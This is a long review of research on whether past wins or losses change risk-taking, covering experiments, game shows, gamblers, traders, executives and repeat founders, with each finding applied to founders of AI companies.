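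This finding casts doubt on applying the house-money effect to business, because most of the experiments present the choice as a gamble, which favours the effect. A founder deciding how much to invest in a new data centre probably sees himself as managing an investment, and on Weber and Zuchel's evidence he might then be more careful when things are going well. If he privately thinks of his whole company as a bet on AGI, the prediction is that he will take more risk. An outside observer can't choose between these predictions without knowing how the founder sees the decision, and founders may describe it differently to investors, to staff and to themselves.

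### Cashing in before the last bet

Imas's experiment on paper and realized losses avoids several of these problems by holding the money and the description constant. He gave each participant $8 in an envelope and let them stake up to $2 in each of four rounds on the one-in-six die bet from the previous section. After the third round, one group settled up, and people who had lost handed over their losses from the envelopes. The other group learned their results but kept the money in the envelopes until the end.

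By then, someone who had staked $2 each time and never won was $6 down. Such a person had the same wealth and faced the same final bet in both groups. Yet the people who had handed over the money became more cautious, while those who had not took more risk. For people whose loss was still on paper, a $1 stake in the final round could win $6 and erase the loss.

Merkle and colleagues repeated the experiment in euros and followed the winners as well as the losers. Someone who bets €2 in all three early rounds has about a 42% chance of winning at least once, and winning exactly once would put them €8 ahead before the last bet. The researchers found that people took more risk in that last bet when their earlier gains or losses had not yet been settled. The effect depends on long shots, which agrees with the Kiel finding about winnings.

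Of the experiments here, this one is probably the most relevant to founders. The two groups of winners had the same winnings and the same record, so neither greater wealth nor growing trust in their own judgement can explain the difference in their risk-taking. They differed in whether the money had changed hands, which lends some support to the earlier prediction about founders with unsold shares.

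The comparison is between people with paper gains and people who have cashed in, so it doesn't by itself establish that people with paper gains take more risk than people who have won nothing. The two groups would also differ if cashing in reduced risk-taking and paper gains had no effect on it. In that case, a founder with paper gains would be no bolder than he was before he succeeded, only less cautious than if he had cashed in.

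A second problem is that the money in the envelope is a windfall. Experimenters can rarely take money from participants' own pockets, so they hand some out first. Even the participant who lost $6 left with $2 more than he came with. Both groups received the same envelope, so the windfall can't explain the difference between them. But if windfalls make everyone more willing to gamble, the experiment may be a poor guide to how people treat paper losses or gains on their own money.

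In the laboratory, settling up covers the entire gain or loss, but founders can sell only some of their shares. A founder worth $2 billion on paper might sell $50 million of shares and keep the rest. That sum would make almost anyone rich, but 97.5% of his gain is still on paper. The experiments do not show whether a partial sale closes the whole account or only the part he sold.

### From a $9 bet to a fortune

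Small bets let experimenters separate the psychological effect of a win from the effect of being richer, which would be almost impossible in a founder's career. Someone with $100,000 whose utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, as in the standard example, would pay only about a twenty-fifth of a cent to avoid the risk in a $9 coin toss. Winning $30 beforehand would make virtually no difference, so if the win does change her behaviour, greater wealth can't be the reason.

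These results are hard to apply to founders because none of the experiments gives people enough money to change their lives. A founder who sells a company may become a thousand times richer, and ordinary economic theory already predicts that he will make larger bets. Any house-money effect would come on top of that, and the experiments don't measure how large it would be at that scale. It might grow with the size of the win, or disappear once the founder starts to treat his investments as a serious job.

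A student who tosses a coin for $9 after winning $30 is risking less than a third of his winnings. A founder who sold a company for $200 million would match that by putting $60 million into the next one, but some founders put in nearly everything. Under the editing rule, a prior win should cushion losses less as the stake approaches the full amount of the win, so the student's choice is very weak evidence of how a founder who stakes his whole fortune would behave.

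People in these experiments also usually make the second choice minutes after the first, whereas a founder may start his next company two years after selling the last one. By then he may have got used to being rich, and any house-money effect may be gone. Dan suggests that the effect may fade and calls for studies that follow people over time.

Finally, founders differ from students and the general public, and many had taken a large risk before they had any winnings to gamble with. If a founder was always bold, success isn't needed to explain why they take risks afterwards. Testing this requires comparing the same person's risk-taking before and after a win, with their own money and over a longer period than a single laboratory session.

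## Gamblers, game-show contestants and traders after wins and losses

The television show *Deal or No Deal* offers ordinary people gambles that few universities could afford to fund. A contestant picks one of 26 closed briefcases, each holding a different prize. In the Dutch version, the prizes range from one cent to €5 million. She then opens some of the other cases, which rules out the prizes inside them, and a "banker" offers her a sure sum for her own case. She can accept and stop playing, or refuse, open more cases and get a new offer. If she refuses nine offers, she gets the prize in her case.

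*Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008) analysed the decisions of 151 contestants on the game show of the same name in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. The Dutch contestants won €227,000 on average, about nine years' income for a median Dutch household. The show suits this question because contestants need almost no skill and can see the remaining prizes on a scoreboard. The average remaining prize rises when a contestant opens a case with a small prize and falls when the prize is large. The cash offers to stop playing start at around a tenth of that average and climb to roughly all of it in the last rounds. A contestant who refuses an offer above the average therefore accepts a lower expected payout in order to gamble.

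A Dutch contestant called Frank did this twice. In the seventh round he opened the case with €500,000, his last big prize, and the average of his remaining prizes fell from €102,006 to €2,508. He refused the next three offers. By the last one, he had an even chance of winning €10 or €10,000, and he turned down €6,000 and won €10. Susanne, a very lucky German contestant, ended with an even chance of €100,000 or €150,000. She refused a sure €125,000 and won €150,000.

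To look for a wider pattern, Post and colleagues classified contestants by where they could stand after opening one more case. A contestant was a loser if even the best result would leave her in the worst-placed third for that round, and a winner if even the worst result would leave her in the best-placed third. The table shows the share of offers each group accepted from the second round on, so a lower share means more gambling. It also includes 40 Dutch students who played the game in a classroom for much smaller sums.

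| Version | Average prize at the start | Losers | Neutral | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | about €400,000 | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| Germany | about €25,000 | 3% | 17% | 13% |
| United States | about €100,000 | 8% | 18% | 14% |
| Students | about €40 | 3% | 21% | 19% |

Both good and bad luck seem to make people bolder, but the evidence is much weaker for good luck. Across the three television versions, the published percentages imply that losers accepted 23 of 301 offers, neutral contestants 60 of 288 and winners 49 of 301. A gap as large as the one between losers and neutral contestants would hardly ever arise by chance, but one as large as the gap between winners and neutral contestants would arise about one time in six, even if each decision were independent.

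These raw shares don't account for the exact offers and prizes that people faced, so Post and colleagues also estimated each group's attitude to risk. Their estimates imply that a neutral Dutch contestant would give up a coin toss between nothing and €100,000 for about €7,500 for certain, while a winner would want about €10,800. The amount is also higher for winners in Germany, at about €31,000 compared with €24,000 for the neutral group. In the United States it is lower for winners, at about €32,000 compared with €43,000, which would make them more cautious than the neutral group.

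### A reference point that lags behind

Post and colleagues favour the explanation that contestants adjust slowly to their luck. They illustrate it with an even chance of €25,000 or €75,000 and the 1992 formula. Someone whose reference point is the €50,000 average would accept any offer above €44,169. A contestant who had recently hoped for much more might still measure from €75,000 and require €52,255, which is more than the gamble is worth on average. One who had expected much less might measure from €25,000 and require €47,745.

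Even in this example, good luck only makes the contestant less cautious, while bad luck makes her seek risk. A model with a slow-moving reference point correctly predicted 85% of the Dutch decisions, compared with 76% for a version of expected utility theory, though the reference-point model had two more adjustable parameters.

Losers might also gamble more because they have less at stake. Frank might always have been willing to toss a coin for a few thousand euros. To test this, the researchers ran the classroom game again with other students and prizes ten times as large, averaging about €400. In both versions, students stopped in round 6.9 on average. People's luck during the game therefore seems to matter more than the size of the sums, at least up to a top prize of €5,000.

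The contestants had never owned this money, and their gains stayed on paper until they took a deal. These conditions favour the house-money effect, yet the effect on the show is modest. Frank behaved more like someone who expected to win a lot and is about to miss out than like someone who has already made a fortune.

### Gamblers with their own money

Sports betting lets researchers follow people who stake their own money, although usually in small amounts. *Socioeconomic Status and Risk-Taking Anomalies* (Gainsbury, Heirene and colleagues, 2025) uses a year of records from an Australian betting site. A typical player staked between $500 and $650 over the year and lost $30 to $43, while a few heavy bettors raised the average annual stake to around $9,000 or more. The paper describes 4,120 players but lists 5,548 in its main calculations, which is a reason to treat the exact figures with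 care.

The researchers compared each player's betting from week to week, so that they would not mistake a habitual heavy bettor for someone emboldened by a win. For each dollar a player won in one week, he staked $2.19 more in the next. The increase can exceed the win because a player can stake the same dollar again each time he gets it back.

After the researchers adjusted for how much a player had staked in the losing week, each dollar lost led to $0.99 less in stakes the following week. Without that adjustment, each dollar lost seemed to lead to $1.40 more. The adjustment matters because people go through spells of heavy betting, when they tend to lose a lot one week and stake a lot the next, whether or not the loss affects them. Gainsbury and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have mistaken such differences in betting intensity for loss chasing, which is betting more to win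 money back. Their players were still slightly more likely to bet at all after a losing week.

They also grouped players by how well off their neighbourhoods were. Each dollar won led to $1.75 more in stakes in the best-off areas, $4.99 in the middle group and $1.06 in the most disadvantaged. After a loss, only players from the disadvantaged areas clearly cut their stakes, by $1.27 for each dollar lost. They may have become more cautious or run out of money to bet. Postcode is a rough guide to income, and even the best-off group consists mostly of ordinary people, so the figures can't be extended to billionaires. But they show no steady increase in the response to a win as wealth rises.

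In *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking*, Flepp, Meier and Franck (2021) used individual slot-machine records to examine paper and realized results outside the laboratory. They treated gains and losses during a casino visit as paper results and assumed that leaving the casino realized them. If Imas's theory is right, a gambler who is $200 up should take more risk during that visit than at the start of the next one. However, gamblers choose when to leave, whereas Imas decided when his participants settled up. Someone who goes home may already have had enough of gambling, and by the next visit he has had time to get used to the result or spend the money.

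Money from a casino might make gamblers take less risk, not more. Rüdisser, Flepp and Franck (2017) raised this possibility in *Do Casinos Pay their Customers to Become Risk-averse?*, a field experiment meant to revise the idea of house money. Gainsbury and colleagues cite a later study of casino jackpots, by Flepp and Rüdisser, as an exception to the evidence that gamblers take more risk after gains. By contrast, Zhang (2008) watched players in Las Vegas for an undergraduate thesis, *Testing the House Money & Break Even Effects on Blackjack Players*, and found that they bet more after both gains and losses, though the effect of losses was less important.

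### The better poker players chase their losses

Poker, unlike slot machines, involves skill that researchers can measure. Lambrecht (2023), in *More skill, less bias?*, studied two-player online tournaments that cost either $3.50 or $60 to enter. He examined when the 200 most frequent players in each of three datasets stopped for the day. Players who were more likely to continue when ahead fitted the house-money effect, and those more likely to continue when behind were chasing losses.

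Most players showed neither the house-money effect nor loss chasing. In each group, 6.5% to 11% showed the first and 6.5% to 15% showed the second. Lambrecht counted a pattern only if it had less than a 1% probability of arising by chance, so luck can't account for most of these players. In the fast version of the game, the share of players who chased losses was less than half as large at the $60 tables as at the $3.50 tables.

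The players who fitted the house-money effect were less skilled and earned less than the unbiased players, while the chasers were more skilled and earned more, even though chasing hurt them. The chasers won about 54% of their games overall but about one percentage point less when they were behind, which roughly halved their expected profit after the site's fees. Lambrecht doubts that chasing made them successful. He suggests that success may instead have made them overconfident about winning their money back, in a game where ability does help.

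This suggests that a founder with a strong record may be no freer with his money while he is ahead, but may refuse to stop when he is behind because he trusts himself to recover. The evidence is only suggestive, since Lambrecht didn't observe the players before they became good. Some of the chasers may also have been professionals playing until they reached an income target, although that would not explain why they played worse when behind.

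### Chicago and Taiwan

Professional traders handle larger sums than most gamblers, and taking risks is their job. *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?* (Coval and Shumway, 2005) found that proprietary traders at the Chicago Board of Trade regularly took above-average risk in the afternoon to recover from morning losses. *Prior Consequences and Subsequent Risk Taking* (Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) found what looks like the opposite in Taiwan's stock-index options market, where traders took above-average risk in the afternoon after morning gains. This pattern held for all three types of account used by market makers (traders who stand ready to both buy and sell) and for other types of trader.

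The two results may conflict less than they seem to if, as in Thaler and Johnson's experiment, there was no comparison with people who had broken even. Suppose traders take 100 units of risk after a flat morning, 110 after a gain and 120 after a loss. A researcher who compared only gains with losses would conclude that winners had become more careful, even though both gains and losses had made traders bolder. A different Liu makes this argument in *The House-Money and Break-Even Effects on Banks' Short-Term Investments* (Liu, 2010). That study found that Taiwanese banks took more risk after gains than after results near zero, and the most after losses. The same pattern could explain the Chicago result.

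But this can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between winners and losers still has opposite signs in the two markets. Liu and colleagues point out that prospect theory can predict either sign, depending on the expected return, the length of the trading period and the curvature of the value function. In a simple example, a trader holds ten contracts in the morning. Every contract is equally likely to gain or lose money in each half of the day, and the trader judges the day as a whole. The table shows how many contracts he would prefer to hold in the afternoon, with a loss-aversion factor of 2.25 throughout.

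| Value function | Each contract's gain or loss | After a winning morning | After a losing morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved, as in the 1992 formula | +$110 or −$100 | 4 | 9 |
| Straight, with loss aversion only | +$110 or −$100 | 11 | 9 |
| Curved, as in the 1992 formula | +$130 or −$100 | 10 | 8 |

In the first row, which matches the Chicago pattern, the trader who is $1,100 ahead gets little pleasure from further gains and cuts his position, while the trader who is $1,000 down holds just enough to get back to even. Without the curve, the winner increases his position until a bad afternoon would wipe out his morning's gain, and he takes more risk than the loser, as in Taiwan. A better expected return has the same effect even with the curve. So a modest difference in traders' expected returns could reverse the result, without any difference in national character. A founder's response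 to past success would then also depend partly on how good he thinks the next bet is.

The traders' jobs may also affect the results, because a desperate trader could look cautious if an employer cuts the trader's limits after a bad morning. Professionals also differ within one country. *Prior Trading Outcomes and Subsequent Portfolio Risks*, which covers Taiwanese securities dealers from 1996 to 2013, found no significant change in risk after losses of any size, and a change after gains only when the gains had come with little risk. According to Liu's summary of work by O'Connell and Teo, mutual fund managers cut risk markedly after losses and increased it mildly after gains.

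### Skill, belief and budget

If better traders both win more often and take larger positions, winning and risk-taking will go together even if gains and losses don't change anyone's behaviour. The main strength of the Australian betting study is that it follows the same people over time, which removes most of this problem, but not all of it, because people also have good and bad spells. *Deal or No Deal* avoids the problem because no contestant is better than another at choosing a closed case.

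A win can also be evidence of skill. Suppose a trader thinks his method is equally likely to win 60% of the time or 50% of the time. After five wins in a row, he should put the chance that it wins 60% of the time at 71%, which raises his estimated chance of winning the next trade from 55% to 57%. If his utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, the best share of his wealth to stake on an even-money bet is 2p − 1, where p is his chance of winning. That share rises from 10% to 14%, an increase of more than two-fifths, even if he feels the same about gains and losses as before. A founder whose first company succeeded has similarly learned something about his own judgement, though he may read too much into a single success.

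A bettor who has won $500 may also bet more because he has more money, and one who has lost $500 may have to stop. Lambrecht studied only very frequent poker players for this reason, because people who return to the table so quickly have probably not run out of cash. A founder's budget includes other people's money. Investors may offer him far more for his next company after one success, and he can then take bigger risks even if his attitude to risk has stayed the same.

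These alternatives count more heavily against the Taiwanese result than the Chicago one. A trader who has won in the morning has more money and some reason to trust his method, and both would lead him to take more risk in the afternoon. A trader who has lost has reasons to cut back, yet the Chicago traders took more risk after losing. They also bought at higher prices and sold at lower prices than those available earlier. If they had been acting on good information, other traders should have followed them, but Coval and Shumway found that other traders seemed to distinguish these trades from informed ones. In Liu's account of their results, the prices set by such traders reversed sooner than other prices did. The desire to break even therefore explains the Chicago result more convincingly than the house-money effect explains the Taiwanese one. Game-show contestants also reacted more clearly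 to bad luck than to good.

### From one afternoon to ten years

A game show lasts less than an evening, the traders' mornings and afternoons fall on the same day, and the Australian study extends one week ahead. The poker records give some idea of how a result carries over to the next session. Players who fitted the house-money effect waited about 12 hours longer to play again after a losing session than after a winning one. The unbiased players waited 6 hours longer after a losing session, and the result made no clear difference to how long the chasers waited.

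Researchers can't say in general how long people keep judging outcomes against an old expectation, even within a single game. In the Dutch version of *Deal or No Deal*, contestants' reference points seemed to depend more on how the average prize had changed over the previous two rounds than on an equal change since the start. In the German and American versions, reference points stayed closer to their starting level. Post and colleagues think this may be because those contestants played more rounds, with fewer cases left to open near the end.

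A founder who sold a company eight years ago is much further in time from his win than anyone in these studies, so if he still takes unusual risks, it is probably not because he feels he is playing with winnings. The field data apply better to a founder who still owns most of his company, since he makes a new paper gain or loss each time investors revalue it. The data may help explain what he does in the week after a funding round, or after a rival's product reduces the value of his shares by a fifth.

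## Executives and entrepreneurs after success

Chief executives and repeat founders face choices much closer to an AI founder's than a coin toss or an afternoon of trading. But business success is not randomly assigned, so when executives make a bold move after a win, there are at least four possible explanations. They may worry less about losing what they have just gained, which is the house-money effect. The win may have made them overconfident in their ability. They may be repeating what worked. Or they may already have been risk-takers before the win, since bold people are over-represented among big winners.

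| Explanation | What success changes | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| House-money effect | How much a loss hurts | More risk after any gain, even a lucky one, as long as the gain covers the stake |
| Overconfidence | How likely he thinks he is to win | More risk after praise as well as profit, with disappointing results |
| Persistence | What he does by default | More of the same strategy, whether it was risky or safe |
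| Selection | Nothing | The same appetite for risk before the win as after it |

The effect of selection is easy to underestimate. Suppose 500 bold founders each have a 5% chance of making a billion dollars, and 500 careful founders each have a 1% chance. On average, 25 bold founders and 5 careful ones will become billionaires. The share of bold founders rises from half of the original group to five-sixths of the billionaires, so the billionaires' next ventures will look unusually risky even if success hasn't changed any of them.

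Real executives may fit this pattern. In *It's All about Me*, Chatterjee and Hambrick scored the narcissism of 111 chief executives of computer companies and found that the more narcissistic ones produced more extreme and volatile results. Narcissistic executives should therefore be unusually common among both the biggest winners and the biggest losers.

Researchers who start from failures have a similar problem. Probst and Raisch examined 57 companies that had led their markets and made a profit for at least five years in a row before they failed. Such cases can show how a successful company went wrong, but researchers would need to compare them with successful companies that survived to show that success made failure more likely.

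### Escalation was about failure

The original experiment on escalation of commitment found it among people whose earlier choice had turned out badly, so the term seems a poor fit for a winner's growing bets. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Barry Staw (1976) asked business students to play an executive at a company with two divisions. Some chose which division would get $10 million for research and development, while others learned that a previous executive had chosen. They all then read that the chosen division had either done well or declined, and decided how to split another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice themselves gave that division about $13 million on average if it had declined, but only about $9 million if it had done well.

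Staw argued that people put more money into a failing choice to justify having made it. A founder whose company has just made him rich has no failing choice to justify, so this motive can't explain why he would raise his stake. Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) add in *The Paradox of Success* that people who escalate after failing assume conditions will change, while people who persist after succeeding assume they will stay the same. Escalation after success therefore needs its own evidence, which Audia and colleagues set out to provide.

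### Airlines, truckers and a simulated phone company

Audia and colleagues first studied two American industries that the government deregulated, airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980. Deregulation let companies compete on price and enter each other's markets, so most had good reason to change their strategies. The researchers compared the profit margins of 25 airlines and 125 trucking companies in the five years before deregulation with the companies' changes in strategy in the five years after. They tracked strategy through seven ratios in each industry, such as an airline's marketing costs per mile. The less a company's ratios varied, the higher its persistence score.

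Companies that had been more successful changed less. An airline whose past performance was one standard deviation better scored 0.83 standard deviations higher on persistence, after adjustments for company size and a few other differences. In trucking, the figure was 0.24.

Audia and colleagues also found that the more persistent companies suffered bigger declines in performance, though the result for trucking was only marginally significant. The evidence that persistence caused these declines is weaker than the evidence that success leads to persistence, because companies with unusually good results tend to fall back anyway, and the analysis of the declines did not adjust for past performance. In a rough check using the published correlations, without the other adjustments, allowing for past performance shrinks the correlation between persistence and decline from −0.12 to −0.01 in trucking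 and from −0.39 to −0.21 among airlines. The remaining airline correlation is too small to distinguish from zero with 25 companies.

The second part of the study was an experiment in which 168 final-year university students each ran a simulated mobile phone company as its founder. The researchers made some students more successful than others by giving them better advice at the start. For eight rounds, companies gained market share by expanding and spending heavily on sales staff and advertising. Then the simulated government opened up the market, growth slowed, and price cuts and alliances began to work better. The students who had done best tended to stick most closely to the old strategy, and profits fell furthest for those who stuck to it.

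The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, so personality can't explain the difference between them. This makes the experiment the best evidence here against pure selection. But the successful students had received more detailed suggestions about which strategies would work, so they may have persisted partly because they trusted the advice.

When questioned during the game, the successful students reported more satisfaction and more faith in themselves and their strategy. They bought about as much information as the others overall, but less of it from executives who had questioned the founder's judgement in the past. They also set themselves much higher targets, and students with higher targets persisted more. This fits the earlier suggestion that success raises a person's aspiration level. If it does, a founder who keeps raising his stakes may not feel that he is playing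 with winnings.

Persisting with a strategy that worked before can look cautious or bold. The successful airlines kept their strategies stable, but the successful students kept raising their spending after the market stopped rewarding it. A founder who made his first fortune by spending heavily to outgrow his rivals would be repeating his old strategy if he did the same with an AI company, but an outsider could easily think he had become more willing to take risks.

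### The second acquisition

When a company announces an acquisition, its share price reflects investors' opinion of the deal. Billett and Qian (2008), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, found that, on average, the acquirer's share price did not react to a chief executive's first deal but fell after later ones. Executives were more likely to buy again if their earlier deals had gone well, but a good record did not prevent shareholders from losing money on the next deal. Executives also bought more of their own company's stock before later deals than before their first, which suggests that they believed in the later deals.

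Billett and Qian's explanation is self-attribution bias, the tendency to credit successes to one's own ability and blame failures on circumstances. Take the trader from the previous section, who thinks his method is equally likely to have a 60% or a 50% win rate. After five wins and five losses, he should put the chance that the rate is 60% at 45%, slightly below the 50% he started with. If he counts the wins but dismisses the losses as bad luck, he gets 71%, the same as after five straight wins. Someone who reasons this way can become more confident from an ordinary record.

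Later deals might also be worse because executives buy the best targets first. An executive's second purchase would then be worse than his first even if his opinion of himself had not changed. This would not explain why he goes ahead with a deal that loses money for shareholders, but he may do so because he enjoys running a larger company or expects higher pay for it. His purchases of stock count against those motives, since he would be putting his own money into a deal he expected to fail.

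Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, looked for overconfidence in executives' personal finances. A chief executive's salary, reputation and shares already depend heavily on one company, so it is normally wise for him to cash in his stock options early and diversify. They classified executives who held their options until the last possible moment as overconfident. These executives made more acquisitions, especially outside their company's main business, and investors reacted more negatively to their bids. The effects were largest at companies with plenty of cash and room to borrow.

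An executive who holds valuable options without cashing them in also has a large paper gain. That gain might itself make him bolder, and the options measure can't separate its effect from that of his beliefs. Malmendier and Tate got similar results when they instead looked for executives the press described as "confident" or "optimistic", which somewhat supports the idea that beliefs matter. Many AI founders would be equally hard to classify, because they hold most of their wealth in their own companies and may keep their shares simply to keep control.

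Some researchers object to the word "overconfident" altogether. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011), in *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, point out that an observer can call someone overconfident about a coin toss because the odds are known. Nobody knows the odds an executive faces, and even if acquisitions lose money on average, that does not prove that a particular executive was wrong to attempt one. The objection is even stronger for AGI, because there is no average to compare with.

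### Praise without winnings

If success emboldens people by raising their confidence, praise should have some of the same effect as profit. The house-money effect should apply only to profit, because praise gives people no winnings to gamble with. Chatterjee and Hambrick examined both in a study of 152 chief executives of American computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2006. For each year, they added up each company's spending on research, capital equipment and acquisitions, all of which have uncertain returns, and related the total to the previous year's financial results and press coverage.

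Companies spent more on these risky items after good years. The published estimates imply that a company whose return on assets was one standard deviation (17 percentage points) higher spent about 30% more the following year. A company whose shareholder returns were one standard deviation (51 percentage points) higher spent about 11% more.

A profitable company also has more money to spend, which could be a simpler explanation. Chatterjee and Hambrick adjusted for debt and short-term assets and believe this largely rules it out, but two ratios may not capture everything a company can afford. Their method also compared executives with one another as well as with themselves in other years, so some of the pattern may reflect selection, with some people being both bolder and more successful throughout.

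Chatterjee and Hambrick measured chief executives' narcissism without a personality test, using clues such as the size of the executive's photograph in the annual report and the gap between his pay and that of the next-highest-paid executive. In an earlier test of the measure, securities analysts' ratings of 40 of the executives agreed closely with it. The more narcissistic executives adjusted their spending less after good or bad financial results but responded more strongly to praise.

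Chatterjee and Hambrick then examined 131 large acquisitions in a range of industries between 2001 and 2008. They recorded the premium each buyer paid over the target's share price four weeks before the announcement. Premiums were higher when the buyer's shares had done well and when the press had praised its chief executive. The estimates imply that, without any praise, a less narcissistic chief executive would pay about $1.28 billion for a target worth $1 billion, and a highly narcissistic one about $1.29 billion. One highly favourable article would raise those prices to about $1.35 billion and $1.43 billion. Narcissism alone did not predict greater risk-taking in either study.

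The effect of praise is evidence for learned confidence over the house-money effect, but it isn't conclusive. Chatterjee and Hambrick didn't measure confidence directly, and journalists may write admiringly about executives they already expect to make big deals. The executives were also spending mostly other people's money. In the computer companies, they owned less than 2% of the stock on average, whereas a founder often owns far more.

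Malmendier and Tate (2009), in *Superstar CEOs*, studied a more public form of praise, the "best manager" awards given by business magazines and other national media. More than 250 executives won, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Superstar CEO Curse*. Malmendier and Tate matched winners with executives who had been about equally likely to win but had not. This helps account for the tendency of top performers to do less well afterward, a problem in the deregulation study.

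After the awards, the winners' companies did worse than the others in both share price and operating results. The winners received higher pay and spent more time writing books and sitting on other companies' boards. They were also more likely to manage earnings (adjust the accounts to make profits look better or smoother). Companies whose shareholders had strong rights did not decline. Malmendier and Tate suggest watching chief executives more closely after they win, which would be difficult at an AI company whose founder controls the votes.

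The awards clearly changed how executives behaved, but the decline in performance does not show that they gambled. They might have done worse because they were distracted. Chatterjee and Hambrick note that an award could embolden winners or make them afraid of falling from the top. In their data, awards had no clear effect on risky spending, though only 48 of the 542 yearly observations came after an award. Awards may also affect the executives who miss out, which fits better with the evidence on trailing a rival.

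### Successful managers who turn cautious

Two established theories predict that success will make executives more careful. The behavioural theory of the firm holds that companies protect what they have when results are good, and prospect theory implies that people are more cautious when they see themselves as ahead. The students in Staw's study fit this prediction, since they put less money into a division that had done well than into one that had declined. Several studies that Audia and colleagues cite also fit it, including one of 450 Californian hospitals and one of 67 semiconductor producers, in which the better performers made fewer strategic changes.

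Chatterjee and Hambrick suggest that the difference depends on whether people believe they are playing a game of skill. An executive who credits last year's profit to his talent rather than to luck has a reason to bet more. In interviews that the management scholar Zur Shapira published in 1995, executives did not see business risk as similar to gambling, partly because they expected to influence what happened after a decision. An AI founder who thinks he can correct problems as they arise has a similar reason to feel safe, but it would be a poor one if the system could escape his control.

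The studies may disagree partly because Chatterjee and Hambrick measured how much companies spent, while Audia and colleagues measured how much companies' strategies changed. A successful company can spend more and change less by putting extra money into what it already does. Chatterjee and Hambrick acknowledge that their data can't separate such spending from spending on a new direction. If both results apply to AI companies, a founder whose models have improved with every increase in computing power would pay for an even bigger increase, and would be slow to change course if evidence of danger emerged. Buying less information from critics, as the students did, would make this worse.

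### Founders who start again

Executives usually take over an existing company, while repeat founders choose to start another. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) examined 8,753 founders of American companies that received venture capital, mostly between 1986 and 2000. It counted a company as a success if it had gone public or filed to do so by the end of 2007. After adjustments for industry, year and other differences, founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of succeeding in their next venture, compared with 22% for those who had failed and 21% for first-time founders. The often-quoted figures of 18% for first-time founders and 20% for those who had failed appear in a summary of the research, *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Lerner, 2010).

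These figures give a rough test of how much confidence a founder should take from a win. Raising his estimate of his chances from 21% to 30% is in line with the record. Raising it to 60% is far too much, because most previously successful founders in the study did not succeed again.

Gompers and colleagues tested whether the advantage came from skill by separating a founder's choice of industry and year from how well the company did compared with similar start-ups. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with only 18% of those founded in 1985. Good timing seems to be partly a skill, because founders whose first company was in a good industry at a good time were more likely to choose well again. This was also the best predictor of later success. The researchers found no sign that greater wealth explained it.

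Reputation also seems to matter. Engineers and customers are more willing to commit to a founder with a good record, which makes his next company stronger even if his first success was partly luck. Founders who had timed the market well the first time also outperformed their industry peers the second time, which Gompers and colleagues see as a sign of this reputation effect. First-time founders did much better with experienced investors than with inexperienced ones (21% against 14%), but the investors' experience made almost no difference for previously successful founders. They may not have needed the help, either because they were more skilled or because they could already attract good people.

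If skill were fixed and every founder tried again, those who had failed should do worse than first-timers, because they would include most of the unskilled founders. On those assumptions, the published rates imply that about 18% of founders who had failed would succeed the second time. The actual figure is 22%, which may mean that founders learn from failure, or that investors back only the most promising of those who have failed. Chance could also explain much of the gap.

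Founders in this sample who had succeeded were also more likely to start another venture-backed company. The published averages imply that about 12% of them did so before the data ended, compared with about 7% of those who had not succeeded. This could reflect greater confidence or a house-money effect, but investors are also more willing to fund someone with a good record. Many of the other 88% of successful founders had little time to start again before 2000, and some may have funded new companies themselves, which would not appear in the data. Still, successful founders who start again are a small minority, and any study of their boldness leaves out those who stopped after succeeding.

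None of this measures the risks that founders took. A founder who became more reckless might go public less often but build a much bigger company when he succeeded. Repeat founders got their first venture capital when their new companies were 20 months old on average, compared with 37 months for first-time founders. Younger companies are generally riskier, but these averages include repeat founders who had failed before, and investors may back a familiar person sooner.

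*Success, Failure, and Entrepreneurial Reentry* (Hsu, Wiklund and Cotton, 2017) compared two theories about why people start again. If the decision depends on self-belief, success should encourage people to found another company and failure should discourage them. Prospect theory seems to predict the opposite. In two experiments, prospect theory explained the intentions of entrepreneurs who had lost money and whose belief in their own abilities was moderate or low. This may be why so many people try again after a failure that has damaged their confidence. The experiments measured only intentions, which people may not act on. The result also concerns entrepreneurs who had lost money, so it doesn't support the idea that successful founders gamble with house money.

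Research still lacks a comparison of the same founders before and after a big win, and laboratory work on entrepreneurs has so far concentrated on people at an earlier stage. In a 2014 experiment for a doctoral thesis, Zichella examined how entrepreneurs and non-entrepreneurs responded to prior outcomes. He selected participants by their intention to become entrepreneurs and limited the influence of previous business experience, which makes the groups easier to compare. However, such people have not yet had the kind of success that might change them.

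The result about timing may be the most relevant to AI founders. A founder who has twice entered the right industry at the right time has good reason to expect his AI company to attract customers and investors. But his record is much weaker evidence that he can judge whether an AGI would stay under human control, because none of his earlier companies tested that ability.

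## Risk-taking by people and firms that trail a rival

If coming second feels like a loss, companies that trail the rest of their industry should take more risk than the leaders. Early evidence comes from *A Risk/Return Paradox for Strategic Management* (Bowman, 1980), which found that companies with more variable returns tended to have lower average returns than others in the same industry. This was puzzling because investors normally expect a higher average return for bearing more risk. *Content Analysis of Annual Reports for Corporate Strategy and Risk* examined annual reports from the food processing, computer peripherals and container industries and found that troubled companies tended to seek risk.

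In 1988, Fiegenbaum and Thomas used prospect theory to explain how companies' risk relates to their returns. Among companies below a target return for their industry, the riskier ones had lower returns, while among those above it, the riskier ones had higher returns. They concluded that managers who miss the target gamble to reach it, like people facing a loss, while managers who have beaten it take risks only for a better return.

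### How the pattern can arise without gambling

The pattern Fiegenbaum and Thomas found could appear even if managers paid no attention to targets. Suppose half the companies in an industry are steady and have average returns of either 9% or 11% over five years, depending on luck. The other half are volatile and average either 0% or 20%. With a target of 10%, the volatile companies have the lower returns among those below the target and the higher returns among those above it.

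Occasional large losses can also create a negative relationship between measured risk and return. Suppose two identical companies each earn 10% in a normal year and have a one-in-ten chance each year of losing 40%. Over five years, one has no bad years and averages 10% with no variation. The other has one bad year and averages zero, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A researcher would classify the second as both riskier and less profitable, although the two took the same risks. According to *The risk-return paradox for strategic management* (2009), lopsided returns like these explain, on average, most of the negative relationship.

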